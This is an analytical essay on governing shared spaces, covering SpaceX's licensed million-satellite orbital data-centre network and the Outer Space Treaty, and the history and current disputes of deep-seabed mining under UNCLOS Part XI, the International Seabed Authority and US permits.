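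SpaceX answered its critics in March with its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which argues that AI needs far more computing power and that putting it in orbit would spare land, water and electricity grids on Earth. The company says it would start with far fewer satellites and watch their effects before adding more. It calculates that the whole network would take up 0.005 per cent of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometres, counting a ring one kilometre across around each orbit. It also cites its safety record, with one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation (a satellite-year is one satellite working for one year).

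Most of the impressive safety record comes from low orbits, where the atmosphere pulls down a failed satellite within a few years. In the highest Starmind bands, a dead satellite could stay up for centuries. The volume figure is much less reassuring than it seems, because each satellite keeps moving and can hit anything that crosses its path. The new satellites would also be far bigger targets. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their size as 70 to 75 metres. On the rule of thumb that Thiele and colleagues use for long, thin satellites, *σ* would be about five times as large as in the example above.

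Some of the critics are SpaceX's competitors. Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would get in the way of other launches, and Blue Origin wanted the licence to state that it gave SpaceX no right to particular orbits. SpaceX replied that it had never sought to exclude anyone.

Astronomers, who have no such commercial interest, have also raised concerns. *FCC approves 1 million data centers in space* (Brogan, 2026) cites an estimate by the European Southern Observatory that its Very Large Telescope could lose as much as 28 per cent of its field of view to growing constellations. Satellite streaks could also make most images from the new Rubin Observatory in Chile unusable for several hours a night. Other critics worry about what so many satellites burning up would do to the upper atmosphere. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports the FCC’s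 ruling that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

SpaceX used the Outer Space Treaty to argue against an environmental review. American law exempts federal decisions from this review if their effects lie entirely outside the country, and SpaceX cited Article II, which bans claims to territory in space, as evidence that orbit is not part of the United States. The argument is sound on that narrow point, but it leaves nobody to assess the effects, even though the licence allows SpaceX to fly close to other countries' satellites, including Canadian ones (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*).

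Nobody knows how many satellites would be too many. O'Callaghan describes a 2022 study that found room for 12.6 million satellites at altitudes between 200 and 900 kilometres, but only if they moved in almost perfect order. Miles Lifson, who co-wrote the study, calls a simple count "a really ill-posed way to think about it", because capacity depends on how often satellites fail, how well they steer and how high they fly.

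*Millions of satellites orbiting Earth?* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that some astronomers hope the International Court of Justice could slow the launches. The UN General Assembly can request an advisory opinion from the Court by a vote that no country can veto. The Assembly might ask whether a million satellites are compatible with due regard for other countries' telescopes, or whether filling an orbit so densely amounts to appropriation by "use or occupation", which Article II forbids.

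Such an opinion would not bind the United States or SpaceX, but people could cite it in national courts. The Assembly requested an opinion on climate change in March 2023, and in July 2025 the Court answered that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. If the Court took as long to answer a question about satellites, its opinion could come well before SpaceX's first deadline in 2033. But SpaceX may launch much sooner, and a vague answer about due regard would change little.

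### Attempts to bring the rules up to date

The space agencies' joint debris committee issued its first guidelines in 2002. They advise operators to release as little debris as possible, avoid break-ups and collisions, and clear low orbit within 25 years of the end of a mission. The guidelines are voluntary, but governments can make them binding on their own companies through licences. The FCC normally requires satellites in low orbit to re-enter within five years of the end of their mission. In July 2026 it also adopted rules that require operators to share tracking data.

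Compliance has improved. ESA reports that the share of used rocket stages that operators bring down under control rose from 10 per cent to over 65 per cent in a decade. Among satellites lighter than a tonne whose missions have ended since 2020, between 86 and 99 per cent were in orbits low enough to meet the 25-year limit without any action by their operators. Only 57 per cent of heavier satellites will meet it. ESA still considers these levels too low for a sustainable environment.

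Restraint on weapons tests has depended on a pledge. In April 2022, five months after the Russian test, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles fired at satellites from the ground, sea or air. More than thirty countries have since made the same promise. In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to do so. Russia and China voted against and India abstained, so of the four countries that have destroyed satellites this way, only the United States has made the pledge. Russia and China object that the pledge leaves countries free to develop and keep the missiles, and they have proposed a broader treaty against weapons in space. The United States rejects their draft because it lacks verification and would not ban ground-based weapons. One advantage of the pledge is that anyone with a good radar can detect a violation.

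The Moon Agreement of 1979 was the most ambitious attempt to extend the treaty. It declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its parties to set up an international system for mining them when mining is about to become feasible. Opponents in the United States feared that it would discourage private investment. The United States, Russia and China never joined, India signed but did not ratify, and Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024. The agreement has almost no practical effect because the countries most able to mine the Moon are not parties to it.

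The United States took a different approach with the Artemis Accords, a set of political commitments on exploring the Moon that it and seven other countries signed in October 2020. About sixty governments had joined by early 2026. Under the Accords, extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. Countries working on the Moon may announce "safety zones" around their sites, and others should coordinate with them before entering. These zones add some of the detail Article IX lacks by showing where interference is likely and whom to consult.

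China and Russia have rejected the Accords and plan a lunar base of their own. Both they and the Accords' signatories are interested in the Moon's south pole, where craters may hold ice. ASPI Strategist's *Deconflicting activities in new frontiers* quotes the space lawyer Michelle Hanlon, who asks what would happen if China arrived first and announced a 40-kilometre safety zone around the water. Antarctica offers a precedent. In 2013 China asked for a specially managed area around its Kunlun station there. The other governments refused because nobody else was working nearby, and China has since obstructed unrelated decisions.

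New binding rules for orbit are unlikely for now because the UN's space committee has more than a hundred members and decides by consensus. A limit on satellites would also mainly affect one American company, SpaceX. Grossman (2026), in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*, repeats an estimate that Elon Musk, who heads the company, controls two-thirds of active satellites. In 1967 no government had a company like that to protect, and nobody could tell whose businesses a traffic rule would hurt.

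### The bans that still hold

The treaty's defenders can fairly reply that its drafters were trying to prevent a nuclear arms race in orbit and a fight over the Moon, not congestion. In nearly sixty years no government has claimed lunar territory, although several have landed spacecraft there, and none is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, but it said that it already observed the ban. Russia and the United States both accept the rule and disagree about whether Russia is preparing to break it.

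Self-interest explains part of this record, since an orbital bomb was a poor weapon in 1967 and nobody has yet found anything on the Moon worth defending. The wording of the bans has also helped, because a warhead in orbit or a flag planted to claim territory would be a recognisable violation by a particular state. A million licensed satellites may do more damage without any of them clearly violating Article IX's requirement of "due regard", and the treaty created no organisation that could set numerical limits for meeting it.

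## The deep seabed: dividing the proceeds before anyone had mined

Unlike the Outer Space Treaty, Part XI of UNCLOS set up an organisation and rules for sharing the proceeds of future mining. It provided for an international mining company, fixed the percentages that other miners would pay, and set a formula limiting how much nickel the industry could produce.

### A fortune in lumps of rock

Scientists on the British ship Challenger discovered manganese nodules in the 1870s. The nodules form as metals settle out of the water around a small core, such as a shark's tooth, and grow only a few millimetres in a million years. They lie loose on the ocean floor, mostly four to six kilometres down, so a mining machine would gather them rather than dig. Reason's *The Seabed Power Struggle* gives their typical content as 25 to 30 per cent manganese, with up to 1.5 per cent each of nickel, copper and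 cobalt. Most nickel and copper mines on land were working poorer ores.

The most influential estimates came from a 1965 book by John Mero, an American engineer. Mero calculated that the nodules of the Pacific held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, while known reserves on land held enough for 100 years. For copper, he estimated 6,000 years in the nodules and 40 years in known reserves on land. Mero also thought a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metals worth between $40 and $100.

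Mero's reserve estimates were huge partly because he worked from estimates of all the nodules in the Pacific, including those too sparse or too poor in metal to be worth collecting. The cost estimates were guesses about machines that did not exist. But nobody could disprove them, and the oil price rise of 1973 made any new source of raw materials look valuable. Newspapers also reported that Howard Hughes had built a large ship, the Glomar Explorer, to mine nodules, but this was a cover story for the ship's real job, which was to raise a sunken Soviet submarine for the CIA in 1974.

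### Pardo's proposal

Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, presented Mero's figures to a committee of the General Assembly on 1 November 1967. His speech, printed in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), was mostly a warning. A 1958 convention gave coastal states rights over the seabed out to a depth of 200 metres, or further if the depth "admits of the exploitation" of its resources. National territory would therefore grow as machines reached deeper. Pardo cited a Japanese lawyer, Shigeru Oda, who concluded that under this definition every part of the ocean floor already belonged to some country's continental shelf. Whoever governed Guam or the Azores would acquire an enormous area of seabed.

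Pardo expected armed forces to follow the miners, and mentioned a magazine report from the previous month about plans to sink nuclear missiles in capsules off enemy coasts. An American congressman had called the Maltese initiative premature and asked "why the rush?" Pardo replied that governments should consider international control before national claims became irreversible. He also saw that cheap metal from the seabed would hold down prices and shrink the markets of countries that exported the same metals from mines on land.

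Odunton (2012), a later head of the ISA, summarised the two parts of the remedy as the principle of the common heritage of mankind and a "Special agency" to manage the area. The General Assembly adopted the principle in December 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour.

UNCLOS later turned the principle into rules, reprinted in *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) by the International Seabed Authority (ISA). No state or company may claim any part of the international seabed, and the ISA must share the financial benefits with particular regard to developing countries.

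### From a principle to a text

The conference that wrote UNCLOS opened in December 1973, and more than 150 countries eventually took part. Many developing countries wanted the ISA to do all the mining itself, while industrial countries wanted it to license any qualified company that applied. They compromised on a "parallel system" in which companies would mine some sites and an international company, the Enterprise, would mine others. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, helped make this possible in 1976 by offering to help finance the Enterprise if private companies kept guaranteed access.

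While states argued about nodules, the coastal ones took the more certain wealth for themselves. They agreed on national control of resources out to 200 nautical miles, and further where the continental shelf extends beyond that. This gave them nearly all known offshore oil and gas. After the early sessions, Glassner complained in *The Illusory Treasure of Davy Jones' Locker* that nationalism had "eaten away the more enlightened proposals". Broadus (1987) later showed that offshore oil and gas earned about $80 billion a year, almost as much as the world market, from land and sea combined, for every other material that might one day come from the seabed.

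The nodules still caused the most trouble at the conference. One chairman's report, in a United Nations record, called seabed mining an absolutely new subject without precedent. Delegates had so little information that they tested rival payment schemes on a computer model of a hypothetical mine. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built the model.

### What the 1982 text required

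Five terms in the original Part XI and its annexes, as published by the United Nations, mattered most to miners and their governments.

The ISA would own a company, the Enterprise, that mined, processed and sold metals in competition with everyone else. Member states had to finance its first mine, half through interest-free loans and half through debt guarantees, in proportion to their shares of the UN budget. If the mine had cost $1 billion, the United States, which then paid a quarter of that budget, would have lent $125 million and guaranteed another $125 million.

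Every contractor had to promise to sell the Enterprise its mining technology on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if the Enterprise could not buy something equally good on the open market. A contractor could use another firm's technology only if that firm agreed in writing to sell it to the Enterprise too. In some cases, contractors had the same duty to a developing country that wanted to mine a reserved site. The duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

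For up to 25 years, seabed mines could supply only part of the growth in the world's demand for nickel. The ceiling was the growth over the five years before the first mine opened, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. If the world had used 700,000 tonnes in 1984, demand had grown by 3 per cent a year, and the first mine had opened in 1990, all seabed mines together could have produced about 206,000 tonnes a year by 1995. The Enterprise would have had first claim to 38,000 tonnes. No single project could exceed 46,500 tonnes, so the remainder would have been enough for three full-sized private mines and part of a fourth.

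The ceiling suited nickel exporters, including Canada, better than it suited poor countries that exported cobalt. Relative to demand, nodules contain much more cobalt than nickel. Mero estimated that an operation meeting all of America's demand for nickel would produce twice as much cobalt as the country used.

A company would pay $500,000 to apply for a contract and $1 million a year from the start of the contract, long before it sold anything. Once it was mining, it could choose to pay 5 per cent of the value of its metals, rising to 12 per cent after ten years. On annual sales of $400 million, the charge would be $20 million a year at first and $48 million later. Alternatively, it could pay 2 to 4 per cent plus a share of its mining profits. That share would start at 35 per cent and could reach 70 per cent on the highest band of profits, after the company had recovered its investment.

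Fifteen years after commercial mining began, member states would hold a review conference to reconsider the whole system. If they still had not agreed five years later, three-quarters of them could adopt amendments. Once three-quarters of members had ratified them, the amendments would bind every member, including those that had voted against. Existing contracts would keep their terms.

### One side cuts, the other chooses

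A company had to apply for an area big enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data on both. The ISA then had 45 days to choose one part for the Enterprise or developing countries, and the company got the other. The same rule still applies to nodules. An applicant from a developed country may propose up to 150,000 square kilometres, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Current status of reserved areas with ISA* (2024), so each part can be as large as Panama. The reserved parts go into what the International Seabed Authority (2019) calls a "site bank".

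Parents use this method when they let one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice. Suppose a company finds a field worth $1 billion and both sides can see what each part is worth. If the company divides it into parts worth $700 million and $300 million, the ISA takes the larger part and the company keeps $300 million. Because the company is left with the smaller part, it does best by dividing the field evenly and keeping $500 million.

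The rule works less well if the company knows more than the ISA. Suppose the company has learned from tests of its own machine that the western half, where the mud is firmer, will be much cheaper to mine. It might draw the line so that the east looks worth $510 million on the survey data and the west $490 million, while it expects the true values to be $400 million and $600 million. The ISA takes the east, and the company keeps the better half without breaking the requirement to submit its survey data.

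Private knowledge helps the company only if it can predict the ISA's choice. If the ISA tossed a coin instead, the company would have an equal chance of getting $600 million or $400 million, an average of $500 million. An authority that distrusts an applicant's figures may therefore do better to ignore them. But a coin toss would also remove most of the reward for an even split, so only a company that dislikes risk would have much reason to offer one.

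Site reservation gives developing countries access to nodules but no means of raising them. The loans to the Enterprise and the compulsory sale of technology were supposed to provide those means. Developing countries saw these terms as part of the same bargain and thought a reserved site would be worth little without them.

### The American objections

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, when the draft convention was nearly finished. His administration replaced most of the American negotiators and spent a year reviewing the draft. Two sessions passed that year without serious negotiation, according to *Why Did the United States Reject the Convention?*. On 29 January 1982, Reagan announced that the United States would return to the talks and set out its conditions (Reagan Library, 1982). The treaty had to avoid deterring mining, guarantee access for qualified companies, and give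 the United States a say that reflected its interests and contributions. Amendments could not bind the United States without the Senate's approval. Reagan also ruled out compulsory transfer of private technology, funding for national liberation movements, and "other undesirable precedents for international organizations".

Other countries did not meet these conditions. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against, mainly for reasons unrelated to mining. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained, while France and Japan voted in favour. According to Multinational Monitor (1982), James Malone, the American ambassador to the conference, said the mining provisions "would deter the development of deep seabed mineral resources".

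Reagan refused to sign on 9 July. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he praised the rules on navigation and most other subjects, and pointed out that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 per cent of the world's gross national product. He also conceded that "world demand and markets currently do not justify commercial development" of the seabed.

A company planning to invest a billion dollars could reasonably object to a production ceiling, a subsidised competitor and rules that might change after twenty years. The objection to amendments was also sound, since few governments accept treaty changes they have not ratified. The technology rule was less drastic than "mandatory transfer" suggests, because the Enterprise had to look elsewhere first and pay a commercial price. But a firm would still have had to sell its know-how to a rival.

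### The developing countries' case

Developing countries based their argument on the 1970 declaration. If the nodules belonged to everyone, a company that took them owed the owners a payment, just as an oil company pays the government whose oil it extracts. The owners could also decide how fast to sell. Landlocked countries had as good a claim as any other, as one of their delegates told the General Assembly in December 1967, according to a record published by the United Nations.

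UN trade officials estimated that seabed mining might also cost metal exporters as much as $4 billion over twenty years. At a session in April 1975, one delegate said that lower prices would help his own country, which spent about $400 million a year on imported minerals. According to a conference record in the CIA's files, he still supported a strong authority because unplanned mining could ruin projects on land that many poor countries were counting on for development.

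Supporters of the Enterprise argued that royalties alone would give poor countries income from seabed mining but leave them permanently unable to take part in it. Only a handful of companies had the technology, and they might take the best sites before anyone else was ready. This was a serious argument, but it depended on an organisation run by more than a hundred governments being able to mine at a profit in competition with experienced firms, which nobody had shown was possible. The production limits also worked against the promise of shared income, because lower output would leave less to share.

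### A rival law

The United States had already prepared an alternative. In June 1980, while the talks continued, President Jimmy Carter signed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. It allows an American agency to license American companies to explore for nodules and then to mine them. The Act treats mining, like fishing, as a freedom of the high seas that anyone may exercise, and it claims no sovereignty over the seabed.

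Congress presented the Act as a temporary measure until a treaty took effect. It barred commercial mining before 1988 and set up a fund to share some of the revenue internationally. Britain, West Germany, France, Japan and others passed similar laws, and in 1984 eight countries agreed not to license overlapping sites. The Act never lapsed, and it became important again in 2025.

Van Dyke and Yuen (1982), in *"Common Heritage" v. "Freedom of the High Seas"*, argued that the American position had logical problems and that companies would face practical difficulties if they mined without the treaty's protection. An obvious difficulty is that a mining company, unlike a fishing boat, would need to keep competitors off its site for the years it took to recover its costs. The 1980 Act could exclude other Americans, and the 1984 agreement could exclude companies from seven more countries, but neither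 could bind the rest of the world.

### The rewriting of 1994

By November 1993 sixty states had ratified UNCLOS, so it would enter into force a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, and they were about to acquire an international mining company with almost no rich countries to help pay for it. The industrial countries wanted the Convention's rules on navigation and coastal waters, and had less reason to fight over nodules because metal prices had been lower than expected. Informal talks had been under way since 1990.

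The resulting agreement of 28 July 1994 officially implements Part XI, but overrides it wherever the two conflict. Its preamble, printed in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 1994), cites "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches".

| | Part XI as signed in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Member states must finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it must begin with joint ventures |
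| Technology | Contractors must sell it to the Enterprise on request | Buyers use the open market; the ISA may ask contractors and their governments to help |
| Production | A ceiling on nickel for up to 25 years | No ceiling; trade rules apply, including limits on subsidies |
| Payments | $1 million a year from the start, then fixed percentages | No annual fee until mining begins; the ISA sets rates in line with those on land |
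| Changing the rules | Three-quarters of members can bind the rest after a review conference | No such conference; the ISA's Council must first approve amendments by consensus |
| Blocking a Council decision | At least 10 of 36 votes, unless the decision needs consensus | Three votes are enough within some four-member groups, such as the largest investors |
| Site reservation | The ISA keeps one of two sites | Unchanged, but the company that gave up a site gets first refusal on a joint venture there |

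Germany, Italy, France, Japan, Russia and Britain had all joined by the end of 1997. They no longer had to subsidise a competitor or hand over technology, and they had gained enough votes in the Council to protect their interests. Developing countries gave up terms that only the industrial countries could have paid for, but kept the principle of common heritage, the ISA itself and the prospect of royalties.

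The United States signed the new agreement on 29 July 1994, and President Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention that October. *Senate Executive Report 108-10* concluded in 2004 that the agreement met the objections of the United States and other industrialised nations. The Foreign Relations Committee backed ratification by 19 votes to none, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012 thirty-four senators announced their opposition, just enough to deny the treaty a two-thirds majority.

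Supporters and opponents disagree about whether Reagan would have accepted the treaty after the 1994 agreement. *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had*, on the website UNCLOS Debate, argues that the agreement dealt with every concern he raised and would give the United States a permanent seat on the Council. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* replies that the mining rules were never his only objection. The supporters have the stronger case on the specific demands of 1982, but the agreement could not satisfy senators who object to any international body collecting royalties from American companies.

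The United States also has less to gain from joining than other countries did. Since the 1980s it has followed the Convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea, and it claims the same rights under customary law. Ratification would give it a seat at the ISA and give American miners secure title, but these mattered little to most senators while nobody was mining.

### Imagined profits

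Uncertainty probably helped states agree on the principle of common heritage. Nobody voted against sharing the seabed's wealth in 1970, because the declaration left open how much there was, who would mine it and what they would pay. The difficulties began when governments tried to answer those questions.

The negotiating governments knew little about the size of the profits but a good deal about their own positions. The United States had mining companies with the relevant technology, Canada had nickel mines, and Zaire exported cobalt. Landlocked countries knew their geography would not change. This resembles the case in Kolstad's model where one country can do the work much more cheaply than another, and uncertainty about the benefits does not hide the difference. Governments therefore had little of what Young calls the veil of uncertainty when they negotiated how Part XI would divide money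 and power.

Mero's estimates made matters worse because they led each side to believe it had a fortune to defend. The negotiators of 1982 wrote detailed rules for dividing mining income when there was none, and governments reached a deal in 1994 after most of them had stopped expecting quick profits. This supports the hypothesis that agreement is easier when an activity has little present value, though the value governments expected mattered more than the actual value, which was zero throughout.

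The dispute was about principle as well as profits. The International Seabed Authority (2022) attributes the rejection of the Convention mainly to unresolved "philosophical and ideological issues". Reagan's concern about precedents fits this explanation, because a government that opposes compulsory technology transfer on principle will oppose it even if the minerals are worthless. By 1994 the Soviet Union had collapsed and many developing countries were courting foreign investors, so it is impossible to separate the effect of lower profit expectations from that of changed beliefs about markets.

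Hopes of wealth helped in one way, by giving small and landlocked countries a reason to spend nine years on a treaty that also settled fishing zones and the passage of warships, subjects on which the great powers needed their votes. A more accurate estimate of the nodules in 1967 might have prevented the argument over Part XI, but it would also have made it much harder for Pardo to get the seabed onto the agenda.

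The rewriting kept site reservation but dropped the nickel ceiling and the fixed percentages, which depended on forecasts of demand and profit that went out of date before anyone could use them. The rule for dividing a site needs no forecast of metal prices, because a price change usually affects both halves alike.

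## The seabed regime meets its first would-be miner

For a quarter of a century after the regime was rewritten in 1994, companies surveyed the international seabed but none was ready to mine it. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has come closest. It wants to mine nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, and in August 2025 it put the present value of its first project at $5.5 billion. That figure is a forecast, as John Mero's were in 1965, because nobody has yet sold metal from the deep seabed at a profit. The company first planned to mine under the ISA's rules, but in 2025 it sought permission from the United States instead.

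### Thirty-one contracts to explore

All ISA members sit in the Assembly, which sets general policy and approves the budget. A Council of 36 elected members negotiates the mining rules and decides on contracts. Its seats go to big consumers of the metals, the largest investors in seabed exploration, countries that export the same metals from mines on land, developing countries, and regional groups. A Legal and Technical Commission of 41 members examines applications and contractors' annual reports. The Enterprise, the international mining company that caused so much argument in 1982, has an interim director and a budget of $794,500 for 2027 and 2028 together, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

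The ISA has issued 31 exploration contracts, 17 of them for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, to 21 contractors sponsored by 20 countries, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). A sponsoring state is an UNCLOS member that vouches for a contractor and must supervise it. Each contract gives an exclusive right to survey and test for 15 years, and the Council can extend it by up to five years at a time.

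Mining needs a separate contract. The ISA adopted rules for exploring for nodules in 2000, but it has never finished the part of its mining code on exploitation, meaning commercial mining. In July 2026 the Commission's chair reported that many contractors were spending much less than they had projected, which the contractors blamed on the missing rules.

### How a Canadian company got reserved sites

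An applicant for a nodule contract gives up one of two sites, and the ISA reserves that site for the Enterprise or for developing countries. UNCLOS also lets a private company apply for a reserved site if a developing country sponsors the company and has it under "effective control".

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 12,000 people (official documents now call it Naoero), had used up most of its phosphate, once its main source of income. It sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which signed an exploration contract on 22 July 2011. Tonga sponsored Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), which signed one in January 2012. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains that both are now subsidiaries of The Metals Company. The two governments stand to receive payments from any mining, and the company got sites that earlier applicants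 had surveyed.

A serious accident could have bankrupted Nauru, so before going ahead, Nauru prompted the Council to ask what a sponsor would owe if its company caused damage. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, answered in February 2011 that a sponsor must pass suitable laws and supervise its company with care, but does not have to pay for the damage if it has done both. The Chamber applied the same standard to rich and poor countries so that companies would not look for the sponsor with the weakest rules.

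Nobody has defined "effective control". If it means the power to regulate, Nauru controls NORI because NORI is incorporated there. If it means ownership, a Canadian company controls NORI, and it is hard to see how NORI qualified for a reserved site. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates made some progress in July 2026 by treating control as a question of fact, but they have not settled the issue. Reserved sites were supposed to give poor countries a part in the industry, and so far Nauru has mostly acted as a sponsor. But Nauru could not have explored the site alone, and the Enterprise has no money to explore it.

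### Nauru's two-year clause

On 25 June 2021 Nauru invoked a clause in the 1994 agreement meant to protect would-be miners from open-ended talks. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application using the Convention and whatever rules exist by then. Nauru's request gave the Council until 9 July 2023.

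An application might have been very hard to stop. Once the Commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority within each of its voting groups. If two of the four members that represent the largest investors had supported NORI, the plan would have passed even if the other 34 Council members had voted against it, because the two opposing votes in that group would not have been a majority.

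The Council missed the deadline, but the clause had no immediate effect because NORI had not applied. Governments also disagreed about whether the word "consider" left them free to refuse. The Council set a new, non-binding target of 2025 and missed that as well.

The Council of the International Seabed Authority can adopt the mining code only by consensus, so a single member can hold up the rules, although even 34 members might be unable to stop a mine. *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* (Bottollier-Depois, 2025) reports that members finished a line-by-line reading of all 107 draft regulations in July 2025. Much of the text was still in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

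The July 2026 session also ended without a code. Delegates had made progress on test mining and protecting whistle-blowers, but they still disagreed about the rights of nearby coastal states, rules against monopolies, and how to charge miners for environmental damage. "How can we quantify what we do not yet know?" one observer asked. The Council will resume work in March 2027.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to mine

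By the end of that session, 46 countries, including Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom, supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause. They argue mainly that scientists know too little about the deep ocean to predict what mining would do to it, and that the damage may be irreversible. Some animals live attached to the nodules, which take millions of years to grow. Tracks that a test machine left on the Pacific floor in 1979 were still visible more than forty years later. Vanuatu also wants to know how mining would affect tuna fisheries.

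Some objections are about money. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Assembly about a consultants' report on countries that mine the same metals on land. According to the report, South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax revenue. The ISA is supposed to help developing countries that suffer such losses, but the consultants concluded that it could not afford to compensate them and still have money left to share.

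Nauru wants the income from mining and has pressed the ISA to finish its rules. China, Japan, India and Russia also want the rules finished, and in July they opposed a general review of the seabed regime because it would take time from the negotiations. Supporters of mining argue that nickel mines on land clear rainforest, whereas nodules lie loose on the ocean floor. Gerard Barron, who heads The Metals Company, called the work "picking up rocks" and described calls for a moratorium as "virtue signaling", according to Greenpeace's *The Metals Company CEO claims destructive industry is only “picking up rocks”* (2026).

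Barron's description leaves out the animals that live on the rocks and the clouds of sediment that the machines would stir up. The comparison with mines on land is fairer, but it supports seabed mining only if metal from the sea would replace metal from the rainforest. If it added to the total supply instead, mining could damage both the seabed and the rainforest.

### A permit from Washington

In March 2025, while the Council was meeting, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which the United States had passed in 1980 as a stopgap. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order directing the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, to process such applications faster, including those for areas beyond national jurisdiction. The order was meant to secure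 a domestic supply of important minerals and reduce American dependence on rival countries.

The subsidiary, TMC USA, applied for two exploration licences in July 2025. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, and on 19 March TMC USA replaced one of its applications with a combined one. NOAA published it in August, announced a public hearing for 13 October and took comments until 19 October. NOAA judged the application "fully compliant" with the Act's information requirements in its notice, *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026). An applicant that reaches roughly this stage gets priority over the area, according to JD Supra's *A New Era for Deep Sea Mining*.

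The lawsuit of 30 September concerns TMC USA's other application, which is for exploration only. NOAA had certified it, a formal step towards a licence. The Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity argue that NOAA broke the 1980 Act by withholding relevant documents from the public, including studies of the likely effects. The Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) sets out their case. If they win, NOAA may have to repeat part of its review, but the ruling would not directly stop the combined application, which the agency has put online.

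On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on the combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). It had earlier expected the process to end by the first quarter of 2027. In August NOAA still had to certify the application and publish a draft environmental impact statement, so a December decision would be quick. No decision had appeared by 5 December.

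The United States is also opening the seabed in its own waters, where miners need no permission from the ISA. In November it awarded its first exploration leases there. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. That is about 19 cents an acre, which suggests that buyers still think seabed minerals are unlikely to pay off.

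### Does an American permit break international law?

UNCLOS bars claims to the international seabed or its minerals and forbids its members to recognise such claims. In 2025, Leticia Carvalho, the ISA's Secretary-General, warned that a country that mined on its own would be breaking international law, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. France and Spain took the same position at the July 2026 session.

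The United States has not joined UNCLOS, so the legal case against it depends on customary law, which binds states because nearly all of them follow it and accept it as law. Critics can point to the Convention's 172 parties and to the 1970 declaration on the common heritage of mankind, which the United States voted for. But the United States has held since before UNCLOS that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, and a state that consistently objects while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it. In July, American officials added that their rules set strong environmental standards, and that they had only announced that they had received applications and had approved none.

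No court has decided who is right. Carvalho proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber whether the ban on appropriating the seabed is now customary law, and whether ISA members must refuse to recognise rights to minerals that others take from it. Russia supported the request, and China supported it in principle. Many other members wanted more time to refine the questions, and Australia said nobody had yet considered whether an opinion was necessary. The Assembly put the matter off until 2027. Caution makes sense because an opinion that the rule does not bind the United States would do the ISA more harm than having none.

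The company also depends on businesses in countries that have joined UNCLOS. Allseas, an engineering group based in Switzerland, supplied the ship for the company's mining trials, and a Japanese smelter has tested its nodules. Switzerland and Japan are bound by the Convention, whatever the law requires of the United States. If governments like theirs stopped companies from helping, an American permit would be much less useful.

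The American applications also cover about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved sites, an area nearly as large as Austria. Developing countries could therefore lose sites they had kept after the 1994 rewriting.

### The first contractors to sue

In July 2025 the Council asked for information from contractors that might be breaking their obligations. Carvalho wrote to all 21 contractors the following January. None reported a problem, but NORI replied that the inquiry was unlawful. In March 2026 the ISA told NORI that it needed "specific attention" for possible non-compliance and asked for more information by 31 May. In April NORI asked the Commission to explain its questions and their legal basis, and the chair replied that the Commission was not in session.

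NORI and TOML sued the ISA on 5 June, in the first contested cases brought before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. They asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry until it had decided the cases. NORI also asked the Chamber to stop the ISA from using the inquiry against NORI's application to extend its contract.

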